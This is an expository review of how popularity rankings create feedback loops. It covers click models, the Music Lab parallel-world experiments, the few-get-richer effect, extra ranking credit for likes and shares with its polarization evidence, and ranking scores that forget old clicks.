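### Visitors who inspect items in order

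Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues connect the cascade model to Herbert Simon's 1955 account of "satisficing", in which people search until they find something good enough. Each visitor takes the first item whose benefit to them exceeds a threshold, so click chances depend only on how often each item passes the threshold.

The paper doesn't calculate how often each order wins under this model, but its formula gives the answer for two items. With B on top, 40% of visitors click B, and 36% skip B and click A. A one-click lead for B therefore lasts with probability 1 − 0.36/0.40 = 10%, while one for A lasts with probability 73%. B ends on top in about 7% of runs.

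This is a third of the chance in the one-click model, although B's share of clicks when on top is similar, at 53% in the cascade model and 57% in the one-click model. The chance depends on how far that share exceeds one half, and the excess is less than half as large in the cascade model. An analyst who picked the wrong click model could therefore predict the final shares fairly well but be badly wrong about how often B ends up on top.

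The cascade result also depends on the items' absolute appeal, even when A stays one and a half times as appealing as B. With appeals of 0.9 and 0.6, most visitors accept whichever item comes first, and B ends on top in 18% of runs. With appeals of 0.06 and 0.04, nearly all visitors read past the first item, and B can't stay on top. These three lists behave identically in the one-click model, where only the ratio of the appeals matters.

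### Other ways of choosing

In the position-based model, a visitor may click both items or neither, and the size of the lead changes only when a visitor clicks exactly one. If visitors always examine the top place and examine the lower one half the time, then when B, the less appealing item, is on top, 28% of visitors click only B and 18% click only A. B ends on top in 19% of runs.

Analytis, Cerigioni and colleagues also consider visitors who choose only among the top few items. If some visitors look at nothing but the first item and the rest choose between both by appeal, B can last on top when more than one visitor in six looks only at the first. When a quarter do, B ends on top in 17.5% of runs. (Visitors who find a tie consider both items in this model.)

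Even visitors who reason carefully can put the less appealing item on top if they learn from one another. *Social Learning of Ranking* (Haddadan and Gao, 2026) models agents who say which of two items is better. Each agent has a private signal that is right with probability above one half, sees the earlier answers about the same pair, and gives the answer more likely to be correct. If the signal and the earlier answers together make both answers equally likely, the agent follows the signal.

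The first two agents therefore report their own signals. If they disagree, their answers cancel and the next two start afresh. If they agree, their two answers outweigh any single signal, so the third agent copies them, as does everyone after. With signals that are right 60% of the time, two agents are both wrong with probability 0.16 and both right with probability 0.36. An answer locks in after fewer than four agents on average, and it is wrong with probability 0.16/0.52, or 31%.

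This chance stays above zero for any signal that is sometimes wrong, with no threshold like β = 1.5, although it is only 1.2% for signals that are right 90% of the time. Once copying starts, later answers add no information, whereas in a click-driven list the lower item always gets some clicks.

| How visitors choose between A and B | Chance that B ends on top |
|---|---|
| One click each, β = 2 | 21% |
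| Position-based, lower place examined half the time | 19% |
| A quarter look only at the top item | 17.5% |
| Cascade, appeals 0.6 and 0.4 | 7% |
| Agents with 60% accurate signals who see earlier answers | 31% |
| Smooth model, α = 1 | 0 |
| Smooth model, α = 2, one starting click each | 31% |

In the row for agents with signals, A is the truly better item, so the 60% measures accuracy rather than taste. Haddadan and Gao find that in a longer list, the combined answers about all pairs can still approximately identify the best items, even though many individual pairs settle on the worse item. A popularity ranking keeps only one count per item, so it can't average out its mistakes this way.

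All these models also assume that old clicks never lose their weight. *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks* (Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca, 2026) presents a model in which only the latest round of engagement affects the next. If quality plays no role, one channel eventually takes all the attention. Each channel's chance of being the winner equals its initial support, weighted by its supporters' influence, plus a correction for the platform's promotion of popular channels. If every channel has some intrinsic quality that attracts users, no channel can win permanently. When that attraction is weak, one channel can still dominate for a long time before another replaces it, and the useful measure is then the fraction of time each channel spends on top.

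## What happened when the same ranking was run several times with real people?

The probability that B ends on top describes many runs of the same list, but a live site runs only once. If B leads a real list, visitors may like B better, or B may lead by chance, as it does in 21% of runs of the worked example. As with Pólya's urn, we often can't tell which from the log of a single run.

Salganik and Watts (2009) illustrate the problem in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* with the first Harry Potter book, which eight publishers rejected. A fan can say that readers wanted exactly this book and the publishers misjudged them, and someone who thinks its success was partly luck can't refute that. Settling the question would require rerunning history several times from publication day.

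Experimenters can approximately rerun a ranking on a website by making several copies of a list, called parallel worlds, that all start from the same counts. They send each arriving visitor to one world at random and show that visitor only what happened there. Random assignment makes the groups of visitors alike, so if the worlds differ by more than sampling error, feedback is responsible. The experimenters also run a world where visitors see a random order and no counts, to measure each item's appeal and how much two groups would differ without feedback.

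The number of worlds limits what an experiment can detect. In the worked example, the chance that at least one world ends with B on top is 37% with two worlds, 60% with four and 84% with eight.

### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built an online music market called the Music Lab. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most from a website for American teenagers, chose among 48 songs by unknown bands. A participant clicked a song in a menu, rated it while it played, and could then download it. The researchers measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world.

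The site sent a fifth of the participants to an independent world, where the menu showed only the names of bands and songs, in random order. The rest went to one of eight social-influence worlds, where the menu also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. About 700 people entered each influence world. About 1,400 entered the independent world, so that the researchers could split it into two halves, each the size of an influence world.

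They ran the whole design twice, with different displays. The first experiment (7,149 people) showed the songs in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, shuffled for each participant, so the download counts could influence people but no song had a consistently better position. The second (7,192 people) showed them in a single column sorted by downloads, a popularity ranking with visible counts.

In the influence worlds of the first experiment, participants had about a 20% chance of listening to the most downloaded song and a 7% chance of listening to one of average popularity. In the sorted column, the figures were almost 50% and about 5%. Visible counts alone thus made the most downloaded song about three times as likely to be listened to as an average song, and adding sorting made it about ten times as likely.

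The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If m_i is the share of song i and there are S songs, then

G = Σ_i Σ_j |m_i − m_j| / (2S)

This is 0 when all songs have equal shares and close to 1 when one song has everything.

| | Grid in random order | Column (sorted in the influence worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Eight influence worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

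Every influence world was more unequal than the independent world in the same experiment, and every sorted world was more unequal than every grid world.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and then over songs. If the worked example ran in many worlds, A's share would settle at 3/4 in 79% of them and at 3/7 in the others, so two worlds would differ by about 11 percentage points on average. Two worlds with shuffled lists and 1,000 clicks each would still differ by nearly 2 points through sampling error, so the measure needs the split independent world as a baseline.

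In both experiments, the influence worlds differed from one another significantly more than the two halves of the independent world did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher with the sorted column than with the grid, but this comparison is weaker, with a p-value of about 0.06. The two experiments also ran one after the other on different people (36% of the first group were women, against 74% of the second), and they differed in layout as well as sort order.

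The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly in the other worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The theory of terminal rankings predicts a similar pattern, because two items can stay in the wrong order only if they are neighbours with similar appeal, and most such pairs are in the middle of the list.

Knowing the songs' appeal helped surprisingly little in predicting the result of a particular world. Salganik and Watts added up the errors in the predicted download shares of all 48 songs. In the sorted worlds, guessing an equal share for every song gave a total error of 0.77, and using the shares from the independent world reduced it only to 0.65. Some of the remaining error is sampling noise, but predictions based on excellent market research would still have been mostly wrong.

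### A second audience and a false chart

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 people they had contacted through an unrelated study. These participants were older, more international and more often male, and they listened to twice as many songs. The replication was much smaller than the original, with only two influence worlds. Inequality was again higher in the influence worlds than in the independent one and reached about the same level as before.

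Unpredictability was again higher with influence than without it, but seemed lower than in the earlier sorted worlds. Salganik and Watts suspect that people who sample seven songs instead of three or four are less likely to miss a good one low in the list. In the terms used here, such visitors have a smaller β. Success in one audience was almost no help in predicting success in the other. Forecasting an influence world in one experiment from an influence world in the other reduced the error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other.

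A different follow-up tested whether false popularity can become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let download counts build up among the earliest of the 12,207 participants, then inverted them in some worlds. The most downloaded song swapped counts with the least downloaded, the second with the second-last, and so on. After that, they counted new downloads accurately.

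For most songs, the false popularity became self-fulfilling, but the very best songs climbed back over time. The inversion also weakened the relation between appeal and popularity, and participants in the inverted worlds downloaded fewer songs in total.

Both the persistence and the recovery fit the theory of terminal rankings. A few songs far better than their neighbours are enough to break the reversed order, while songs of similar appeal can stay where the false chart put them.

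*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery could work when people see one another's choices. Many people follow the majority, but some choose the better option, which gives later people a reason to do the same. In the smooth model, the better item recovers when α is below 1, or when α is above 1 and the item starts inside its own basin.

### Position without counts

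*Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) points out that a menu sorted by visible download counts uses social influence twice, through the counts and through the order. The grid experiment showed the counts but didn't sort by them. Another team tested sorting by downloads with the counts hidden.

For *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recommend science stories from a list of 100. Nobody saw any votes or learned how the site ordered the list. The 1,518 people whose data the researchers kept cast about nine votes each. Some saw the stories in a random order, a fixed order or its reverse. Others saw them ranked by popularity or by "activity", which put the most recently recommended story on top. The popularity and activity orders each ran in two parallel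 worlds.

In the random order, a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down. The popularity ranking essentially stopped changing after the first 50 users, who had cast about 450 votes, or fewer than five per story. The two popularity worlds ended up with about the same level of inequality, but different stories led in each. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in the two worlds had no detectable correlation. Both worlds started from the same order and used it to break ties, so the starting order can't explain these differences.

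Sorting by votes therefore produces inequality and unpredictability even if nobody sees the vote counts, which is the mechanism in the one-click model. The activity order gave more consistent results across worlds, and its votes matched the stories' appeal better, but the popularity ranking was better for readers. For most of its users, at least 40% of the first 20 stories they saw were from the most appealing fifth. Most users of the activity order saw a smaller share, and a random order would show about 20%.

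In *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, Hogg and Lerman (2014) then displayed the number of earlier votes next to each story, using the fixed and activity orders, and estimated what people would have done without the numbers. The counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. Users who saw counts opened fewer full articles and recommended 66% of those they opened, compared with 50% when they saw no counts. Hogg and Lerman did not combine counts with a popularity ranking, so their estimate doesn't show how strongly the effects of counts and position reinforce each other when both favour the same story.

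*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform for one-off jobs. Users were about ten percentage points less likely to mark a recommendation as a favourite in place 16 than in place 1. The researchers did not randomise the order, so the gap does not isolate position bias.

### Ordering by estimated quality

If sorting by popularity causes the unpredictability, another order might avoid it. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) shows in theory that a market with visible counts becomes predictable if the site orders products by quality. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) tested a version of this idea on 1,621 volunteers recruited through Google advertisements, in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*.

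Each participant saw ten science stories, opened one, and chose whether to recommend it. The researchers defined a story's quality as the fraction of its readers who recommended it. They compared four displays, each in four parallel worlds of about 100 people: a popularity ranking with bars showing each story's recommendations, a quality ranking with the same bars, a quality ranking without bars, and a random order without bars.

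| Display | Average share of recommendations for the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity order, bars | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality order, bars | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality order, no bars | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random order, no bars | 19% | 0.35 |

With the popularity ranking, four worlds had four different winners, two of which were low-quality stories. Each of those two was the first story anyone recommended in its world. With the quality ranking and bars, two stories of similar quality won two worlds each, and the worlds differed significantly less than under the popularity ranking. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability depends on how a site uses social influence and is not inherent in it.

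The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the comparison suggests. The researchers estimated quality by pooling data from all the worlds, so every quality-ranked world showed the same order at any given moment, and the design itself made those worlds more alike.

A real site would have only one history from which to estimate quality. One of these worlds provided about ten readers per story, which would give each estimate a standard error of about 0.16. The true qualities ranged only from roughly 0.35 to 0.50, so one world's data could hardly have ranked the stories.

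Each world also collected only 30 to 50 recommendations, so two worlds with ten equally popular stories would differ by about five percentage points per story through chance alone. The random-order worlds also had four different winners, although by smaller margins. The significance test treated the six pairs among four worlds as independent observations, although each world appears in three of them. Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 16 worlds per display to distinguish the quality ranking with bars from the random order.

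Neither a story's position nor the bars detectably changed the chance that people who opened it would recommend it, which matters for any site that wants to measure appeal. Position did affect which stories people opened. The top story got about 30% of clicks in the random order and around 40% when the bars were visible. If clicks fell by a constant factor β with each place, a 30% share for the first of ten places would mean a β of about 1.4.

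### From single choices to simulated rankings

Experiments with parallel worlds need many participants, because each whole group yields only one observation. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, instead measured individual choices and simulated the feedback loop. They asked about 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers ten questions with objective answers, such as the number of dots in a picture. A third of the workers wrote their own guesses. The others saw two randomly generated answers, one above the other in random order, and chose the one they thought was better. Half of this second group also saw a label falsely marking the upper answer as the most popular.

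Workers chose the upper answer 52% of the time without the label and 59% with it. Treating the answers as equally good on average, this gives a β of about 1.08 and 1.44. Burghardt and colleagues fitted a model in which a person picks at random with probability r, otherwise takes the upper answer regardless of quality with probability p, and otherwise takes whichever answer is closer to their own guess. If s is the chance that the better answer is the closer one, a popularity ranking is certain to put it on top in the end only if

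s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

Without the label, the estimated p was 0.05, which gives a threshold for s of 53%. With the label, p was 0.21 and the threshold is 63%. If 60% of people would judge A the better answer, A must eventually lead in an unlabelled list, but B can stay locked in at the top forever if the site labels the leader as most popular.

The simulated rankings behaved as the theory predicts. When two answers were close in quality, the worse one often stayed on top even after 20,000 votes, and more often if it had started 10 or 200 votes ahead. The model was fitted to real people's choices, but no participant saw a list that other participants had reordered. The simulations therefore show what the fitted behaviour implies, but do not independently test the feedback loop.

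### Early runs and the long run

All the runs with real people were short by the standards of the convergence theorems.

| Popularity-ranked or count-displaying run | Worlds | Downloads or votes per world | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab, grid | 8 | about 830 | 17 |
| Music Lab, sorted column | 8 | about 1,010 | 21 |
| Lerman and Hogg, sorted by votes | 2 | 1,570 and 2,162 | 16 and 22 |
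| Abeliuk and colleagues, sorted by recommendations | 4 | 30 to 50 | 3 to 5 |

The average song collected about 20 downloads, far fewer than the starting bonus of up to 200 in the Music Lab model mentioned earlier. Under that model, the feedback from download counts was still far from full strength when the experiment ended.

Salganik and Watts argue that more participants would not have changed the results much, because both inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. The curves do look flat on an ordinary time axis, but on the logarithmic time scale of the mean dynamics, the second half of a world's 700 participants covered only about 0.7 units. The curves could easily look flat over so short an interval while still drifting towards different values.

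The experiments therefore rule out a model without feedback (α = 0 and β = 1), but they can't distinguish permanent lock-in from slow convergence. In the smooth model with α = 0.9, for example, the effect of early luck fades so slowly that worlds with 1,000 downloads each would still differ noticeably.

Running the sorted Music Lab ten times longer would take more than 50,000 people in the eight influence worlds alone. Over that run, the differences between worlds that came from early luck would shrink by only about a fifth if α were 0.9, and not at all if the order had locked in. With eight worlds, researchers might not be able to tell these two cases apart even with that many people.

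## Why can a small group of items attract more clicks than a large one?

In the parallel-world experiments, luck decided which of several similar items won. Sorting by clicks can also favour certain items in every run. Germano and colleagues describe one such case, which they call the few-get-richer effect, where a group of items can get more clicks in total when it is smaller. For example, three left-leaning sources in a list of twenty news sources can together get more clicks than seventeen would in a list of the same length.

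### Two classes of items and three types of user

The M items are split into two classes, with M₁ items in class 1 and M₀ in class 0. Users can see an item's class before they click, as they can see a newspaper's name. A fraction p of users prefer class 1, an equal fraction prefer class 0, and the rest are indifferent. In the version that Germano and colleagues analyse mathematically, users with a preference, called partisans here, click only on items in the class they prefer.

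Let g be the chance that a user would pick an item's class if the order of the list had no effect, and let M_c be the number of items in that class. The user clicks an item at rank r with a probability proportional to

β^(M − r) × g / M_c

This is the one-click model with g/M_c as the item's appeal, where M_c is the number of items in class c. A user with no preference between the classes has g = 1/2 for both. With three items in class 1 and seventeen in class 0, each class 1 item has appeal 1/6 and each class 0 item has appeal 1/34, so a class 1 item is 17/3, or about 5.7, times as appealing to this user.

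### The proof

By the theorem, if M₁ < M/(1 + β) and p is small enough, the items of class 1 end up at the top of the list and collect more than half of all clicks. The proof has three steps.

The order with all class 1 items on top can last. Items within each class are equally appealing, so position alone keeps each one ahead of the next. The last class 1 item stays ahead of the first class 2 item because it has both a better position and greater appeal.

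Second, no other arrangement of the classes can last. To an indifferent user, class 1 items are M₀/M₁ times as appealing as class 0 items. This ratio exceeds β because M₁ < M/(1 + β), so the earlier test for terminal rankings rules out any order with a class 0 item directly above a class 1 item. The inequality is strict, so it still holds when a few partisans are added.

Third, the class on top gets more than half of the clicks. Indifferent users split their clicks between the classes in proportion to each class's average position weight, which is higher for the class on top. Partisans add the same fraction p to each class's share.

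By symmetry, a class with more than βM/(1 + β) items ends up at the bottom of the ranking and gets less than half of the clicks. A class therefore attracts more clicks when it is small than when it is large.

Germano and colleagues call the final order unique, but this is true only of the order of the classes, since any order of items within a class can last. They also don't prove that the list settles, but the theorem on strict rankings described earlier shows that it does when p is small.

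If three of twenty items are in class 1, β = 1.22, and all users are indifferent, the condition holds because 20/2.22 is about 9, which is more than three. When the three items start at the bottom, they get 8% of the clicks between them. But the highest of the three draws 4.6 times as many clicks as the item directly above it, so it climbs. Once all three are on top, they get about 83%. If class 1 had seventeen items instead, they would end up with 17% between them.

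The theorem compares small classes with large ones but doesn't rank the small ones. With indifferent users only, a single item ends up with 81% of the clicks, three items with 83% and nine with 87%. The share rises because a larger class at the top of the ranking pushes the other class further down. Germano and colleagues warn that banning some sources of false news could increase total traffic to the rest. In this example, cutting the class from seventeen sources to three would increase its traffic, but cutting it from nine to three would slightly reduce it. In their simulations of the first 100 users, with β = 1.1 and mostly partisan users, the smaller class always got more clicks.

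### How many partisans the theorem allows

The informal explanation in the paper starts with partisans, who concentrate their clicks on the few items they like and so push them up the list. The proof doesn't need them. It works with p = 0 and tolerates partisans only up to a limit, which the paper doesn't calculate. For twenty items and β = 1.22, the second step gives these limits:

| Items in the small class | Largest fraction of partisans on each side for which the class is certain to end on top |
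|---|---|
| 3 | any |
| 5 | 24% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.03% |

Once most of the small class is on top, partisans can keep the rest of it from joining them. Suppose eight of the nine class 1 items hold the first eight places, a class 0 item is ninth and the last class 1 item is tenth. Partisans of class 1 spend nearly all their clicks on the top eight, while the ninth-placed item is the first one from their own class that partisans of class 0 find. Above the limits, the small class may still take all the top places, but mixed orders can also last.

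The paper also does not prove the effect for the middle range, where M₁ lies between M/(1 + β) and βM/(1 + β). Several arrangements can last there, though Germano and colleagues believe the effect persists. With twenty items, this range contains only the even split of ten and ten when β = 1.22, but it runs from seven items to thirteen when β = 2. So at realistic values of β, the limit on partisans restricts the theorem more than the middle range does.

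### Indifferent between classes or between items?

The formula assumes that an indifferent user first picks one of the two classes with equal probability, then picks an item within it. This assumption alone raises the three items' share of clicks from 15%, their share of the list, to 50%. The ranking adds another 33 percentage points, bringing it to 83%.

Elsewhere the paper describes indifferent users as clicking "exclusively based on rank", which suggests a different rule. Under that rule, all twenty items would appeal to them equally, and g/M_c would become 1/20 for every item.

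| Indifferent users choose | Three items at the bottom | Three items on top |
|---|---|---|
| a class first, then an item | 8% | 83% |
| among all items | 1.6% | 46% |

If indifferent users choose among items, partisans must supply all the upward pressure. Let a be the fraction of the list's total position weight that class 1 holds, which is also its share of the indifferent users' clicks. A class 1 item then gains on a class 0 item directly above it when

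p/a + (1 − 2p) > β [p/(1 − a) + (1 − 2p)]

The term p/a is large when the class is low in the list, because its partisans skip everything else. With all three items at the bottom, a is 1.6%, and partisans of each class need to make up only 0.35% of users for the items to start rising. This effect weakens as the items rise. If partisans of each class make up 10% of users, class 1 is guaranteed only 29% of the indifferent users' clicks. All three items are guaranteed to reach the top only if partisans of each class make up at least 38% of users.

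Even then the effect disappears in this example. Three items on top get 46% of the indifferent users' clicks, so seventeen items of the same class would get at least 54%, however many partisans each side has. The three would still get many more clicks per item than the seventeen, but fewer in total.

Germano and Sobbrio, who also use the class-first rule, make a good argument for it, which is that it prevents duplicates from distorting choice. A reader with no leaning who wants one article on a dispute may well treat ten outlets with the same message as a single option. Someone scrolling idly through a list of pictures has less reason to group the items this way. Whether the effect exists on a given site depends on which rule fits that site, and this has to be determined empirically.

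### The picture experiment

Germano and colleagues tested their predictions with 786 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each worker said whether they were a cat person, a dog person or neither, then chose one of twenty buttons that opened pictures of cats or dogs. The buttons formed a vertical list, with only three or four visible without scrolling. The dog pictures all started below the cat pictures, and every picture started with one click.

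The eight conditions paired each of four class sizes with two kinds of button list, one that the site re-sorted by clicks after each worker and one that kept its starting order. The table gives the share of clicks that went to dog pictures. The simulated figures are averages over 1,000 runs of the fitted model, using either the actual mix of workers in each condition or the same mix in all of them.

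| Dog pictures out of 20 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by clicks: observed | 53% | 69% | 76% | 71% |
| Simulated, actual mix | 46% | 56% | 73% | 76% |
| Simulated, same mix | 47% | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| Fixed order: observed | 44% | 37% | 40% | 27% |
| Simulated, actual mix | 41% | 37% | 39% | 28% |
| Simulated, same mix | 44% | 39% | 35% | 30% |

In the fixed order, three dog pictures drew a smaller share of the traffic than seventeen did. When the site sorted pictures by clicks, three drew 71% and seventeen drew 53%, as the theory predicts. Sorting by clicks also raised the dog pictures' share regardless of how many there were, as expected, since 55% of the workers were dog people and the dog pictures started at the bottom.

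The estimated β was 1.22. Without the effect of position, dog persons would choose a dog 92% of the time and cat persons a cat 74% of the time. The fitted model is within three percentage points of every observed share in the fixed order, which gives the class-first rule some support. But the researchers fitted the model to the same data, and only about one worker in seven was indifferent, so the experiment is a weak test of how indifferent people choose.

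The main weakness is that each condition ran only once, with about 100 workers. If their clicks were independent, the 18-point gap between three and seventeen dogs would be about 2.6 standard errors. But clicks in a sorted list aren't independent, so without repeated runs we can't tell how often chance would produce such a gap.

The observed share also peaked at eight dog pictures rather than three. Germano and colleagues attribute this to chance, since 65% of the workers in that condition were dog people. But when they simulated the experiment with the actual mix of workers, the share was still higher with three pictures than with eight, at 76% versus 73%. The imbalance therefore explains only part of the reversal, though the rest is well within sampling error.

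### The same effect with a smooth score

Germano and Sobbrio had earlier found a related result, which they call the advantage of the fewer. In their model, people search for the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to vaccinate a child, and each website reports one of the two answers. Each user has two private hints, one about the truth and one about what most websites say, and prefers sites that agree with these hints. If the hints conflict, the user gives weight γ to the hint about the truth and 1 − γ to the other.

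Their search engine ranks by a numerical score, so the mean dynamics apply without any jumps. Let R be the total score of the class 1 sites. Under their choice rule, a user who leans neither way clicks on class 1 with odds

(M₀/M₁) × R/(1 − R)

Suppose that 20% of users have two hints pointing to class 1, 20% have two pointing to class 0, and the others have conflicting hints that they weigh equally. The mean dynamics are then

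dR/dt = 0.2 + 0.6 × M₀R / [M₀R + M₁(1 − R)] − R

When M₁ is smaller than M₀, the right-hand side is a concave function of R that is positive at R = 0 and negative at R = 1, so it crosses zero exactly once. Every starting value of R therefore leads to the same split.

| Class 1 sites out of 20 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1's long-run share | 79% | 77% | 57% | 50% | 23% |

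Here fewer sites always mean more traffic, including in the middle range. The smooth score simplifies the analysis because it makes the class totals depend only on R. Within a class, the sites are equally appealing and the feedback exponent is α = 1, so the split of clicks among them is random, as in Pólya's urn.

Both models assume the class-first rule, so their agreement isn't evidence for it. If users with conflicting hints chose directly among sites instead of choosing a class first, the factor M₀/M₁ would disappear from the odds, and class 1 would get 50% whether it had three sites or seventeen.

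The effect tends to favor wrong answers because each site in the model is more likely to be right than wrong, so the answer that few sites report is usually the wrong one. Germano and Sobbrio nevertheless find that a popularity ranking helps people learn the truth better than a random order does, provided that users' private information is accurate enough and their preference for agreement isn't too strong.

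### Extra credit for likes and shares

Rarity raises the number of clicks per item. A platform can get a similar result by giving some clicks more weight than others. D'Ignazi and colleagues studied lists of ten news items about a single event, two for each of five political stances from extreme left to extreme right. The groups were the same size, so rarity played no part.

In their first experiment, 432 Americans chose one item from each of four randomly ordered lists, on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change, then said whether they would like or share each one. The experiment produced the estimate β = 1.09 mentioned earlier. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they clicked, compared with 30–40% for everyone else.

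A second experiment with 1,534 people used lists that changed as people clicked. In the plain setting, everyone saw the same list and each click counted as one. In the other, left, centre and right users each had a separate list based only on their own group's clicks, and a click followed by a like or share counted as 101. Each setting ran three times per topic, for a total of 24 runs with about 253 clicks each.

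The expected credit for a click is 1 + 100h, where h is the chance of a like or share. This is 51 points for an extreme user with h = 0.5 and 36 for a user with h = 0.35, a ratio of 1.4. At β = 1.09, that ratio is equivalent to about four places in the list.

Under the second setting, clicks on extreme items from the user's own side rose by about 20% among both left and right users, mostly replacing clicks on centrist news. Centrist items ranked 2.4 on average in the common list but 5.5 in the right-wing list, while extreme-right items moved from 7.7 to 3.2. The average extremeness of clicked items rose significantly for every topic except climate change. The gap between what left and right users read widened for every topic except gender.

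The significance tests treat clicks as independent, although all clicks in a run depend on the same evolving list. With three runs per cell, the p-values are probably too small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain similar shifts on most of the topics.

The experiment introduced separate lists and extra credit together, so it can't show how much each contributed. D'Ignazi and colleagues tested each change alone only in simulations, where separate lists widened the gap between left and right more than extra credit did and produced at least as much extremeness.

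### A theory of the extra credit

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a general model that includes credit for likes and shares. The truth is a number θ, and users' beliefs and news items both follow bell curves around it. A user can see which side an item is on but must click to learn its exact position. After clicking, the user may "highlight" the item (like or share it) if it lies within half a standard deviation of the user's own belief. The platform adds 1 to an item's popularity for a click and a further η for a highlight.

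The model assumes that people with extreme beliefs highlight more. In its simplest form, someone at the centre never highlights. The chance that someone is willing to highlight is 39% at one standard deviation from the centre and 86% at two.

The central result is that a larger η increases engagement (clicks plus highlights), the average distance between the truth and what people read, and the gap between what the two sides read. The proof uses an approximation because finding an item's exact average place would require the probability of every final order, which is unknown for more than two items. The paper assumes that the average place improves linearly with the popularity the item would have if position didn't matter. This is exact for two items and fits simulations with twenty items and 5,000 users per run well.

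The click formula also spreads the position bias over the whole list, with weight β^((M − r)/M) and β below 2. With twenty items, moving up one place multiplies the weight by at most 1.035, although the text describes β itself as the effect of one place. So this β can't be compared with the estimates of 1.09 and 1.22. The proof replaces the power of β with a straight line and assumes that the two sides have about the same number of items, which removes the few-get-richer effect.

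One summary formula gets the direction of the result right but exaggerates its size. It makes the clicks on an item proportional to 1 + ημ for every value of β, where μ is the item's tendency to attract highlights. The full expression has an additional constant term, which dominates when β is close to 1. Position then has little influence, so the credit for highlights can't matter much either.

The harmful effect depends on the assumption that users with extreme beliefs are more willing to highlight items. In simulations with this assumption, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. When everyone was equally willing to highlight, the same change reduced the distance from 2.4 to 1.7, because most users hold beliefs near the truth and promote items close to it. *Ranking for engagement* cites Facebook data in which shares of political news cluster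 at the extremes and shares of sport and entertainment don't, so the harmful effect should be confined to political or similarly divisive topics.

The paper also proposes a tax on each highlight and concludes that a higher tax leads the platform to choose a smaller η. Under the paper's own assumptions, however, the platform's choice would change abruptly at a single tax level. Every user clicks exactly once, so engagement varies only through highlights. If the platform values a highlight at 1 and pays a tax τ on it, its profit is a constant plus (1 − τ) times the number of highlights. The platform would therefore choose the largest possible η under any tax below 1 and no highlights under any tax above 1. A gradual response would need some further cost or benefit that the model lacks.

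### What the Facebook surveys support

In January 2018 Facebook began giving more weight to comments, shares and reactions in its news feed, a change it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". *Ranking for engagement* treats this as an increase in η and compares surveys from before and after the change.

The Italian data cover 26,558 people interviewed between June 2017 and June 2018. After the change, the share who placed themselves outside the political centre rose by 4.6 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among others. The average share before the change was 36%. A measure of hostility between supporters of different parties also rose more in the first group. The paper's text gives this increase as 0.9 of a standard deviation, but its estimates (0.067, with a standard deviation of 0.57) give about 0.12.

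The survey had no question about Facebook, so the researchers rely on internet use as a proxy. The effect on political position became significant only in the third month after the change, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The estimates remain similar when the researchers drop January to March and extend the later period to December. This makes the election a less likely explanation, although the campaign could have affected internet users' opinions beyond March.

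The American data, from the Pew Research Center, do identify Facebook users. Among 11,234 respondents, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 7 percentage points more for Facebook users than for users of other social media. The average before the change was 19%. Without the 2016 surveys, the estimate is still about 7 points but is no longer significant at the 10% level. Only one survey from before the change then remains to check for an earlier trend.

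These comparisons are consistent with the theory, but they include no data on rankings or on what anyone read. Facebook's update also made feeds more personal, so even a clean estimate would combine the effects of two changes, as in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues. In randomised trials around the 2020 American election, however, replacing Facebook's ranked feed with a chronological one, or removing reshared posts, changed what people saw over three months but had no significant effect on their political attitudes. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio reply that three months may be too short, and that changing the feeds of a few users leaves the feedback loop in place for everyone else. The second point follows from their model, in which each person's list depends on what all the others click and share.

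## What if old clicks are forgotten or new items keep arriving?

The models so far count every click equally and keep the same items throughout. Many sites instead sort by recent clicks, so that last year's favourite doesn't stay on top for ever, and add new items every day.

### Scores that forget

A simple way to discount old clicks is to give the newest one a constant weight ε, the forgetting rate. After each click, A's score x becomes

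x(n+1) = x(n) + ε × [I − x(n)]

where I is 1 if the click went to A and 0 if not. With ε = 0.01, the last hundred clicks carry 63% of the total weight. Norman, in *Limiting Distributions for Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models*, studied the same kind of recursion for psychology experiments, where x is the chance that a subject gives one of two responses.

The mean dynamics are still dx/dt = p(x) − x, so the rest points and their stability don't change. But each click now advances time in this equation by ε, however old the list is. In the smooth model with α = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, halving a deviation now takes about 700 more clicks, whether the list has had a thousand or a billion, instead of a thousandfold growth in clicks.

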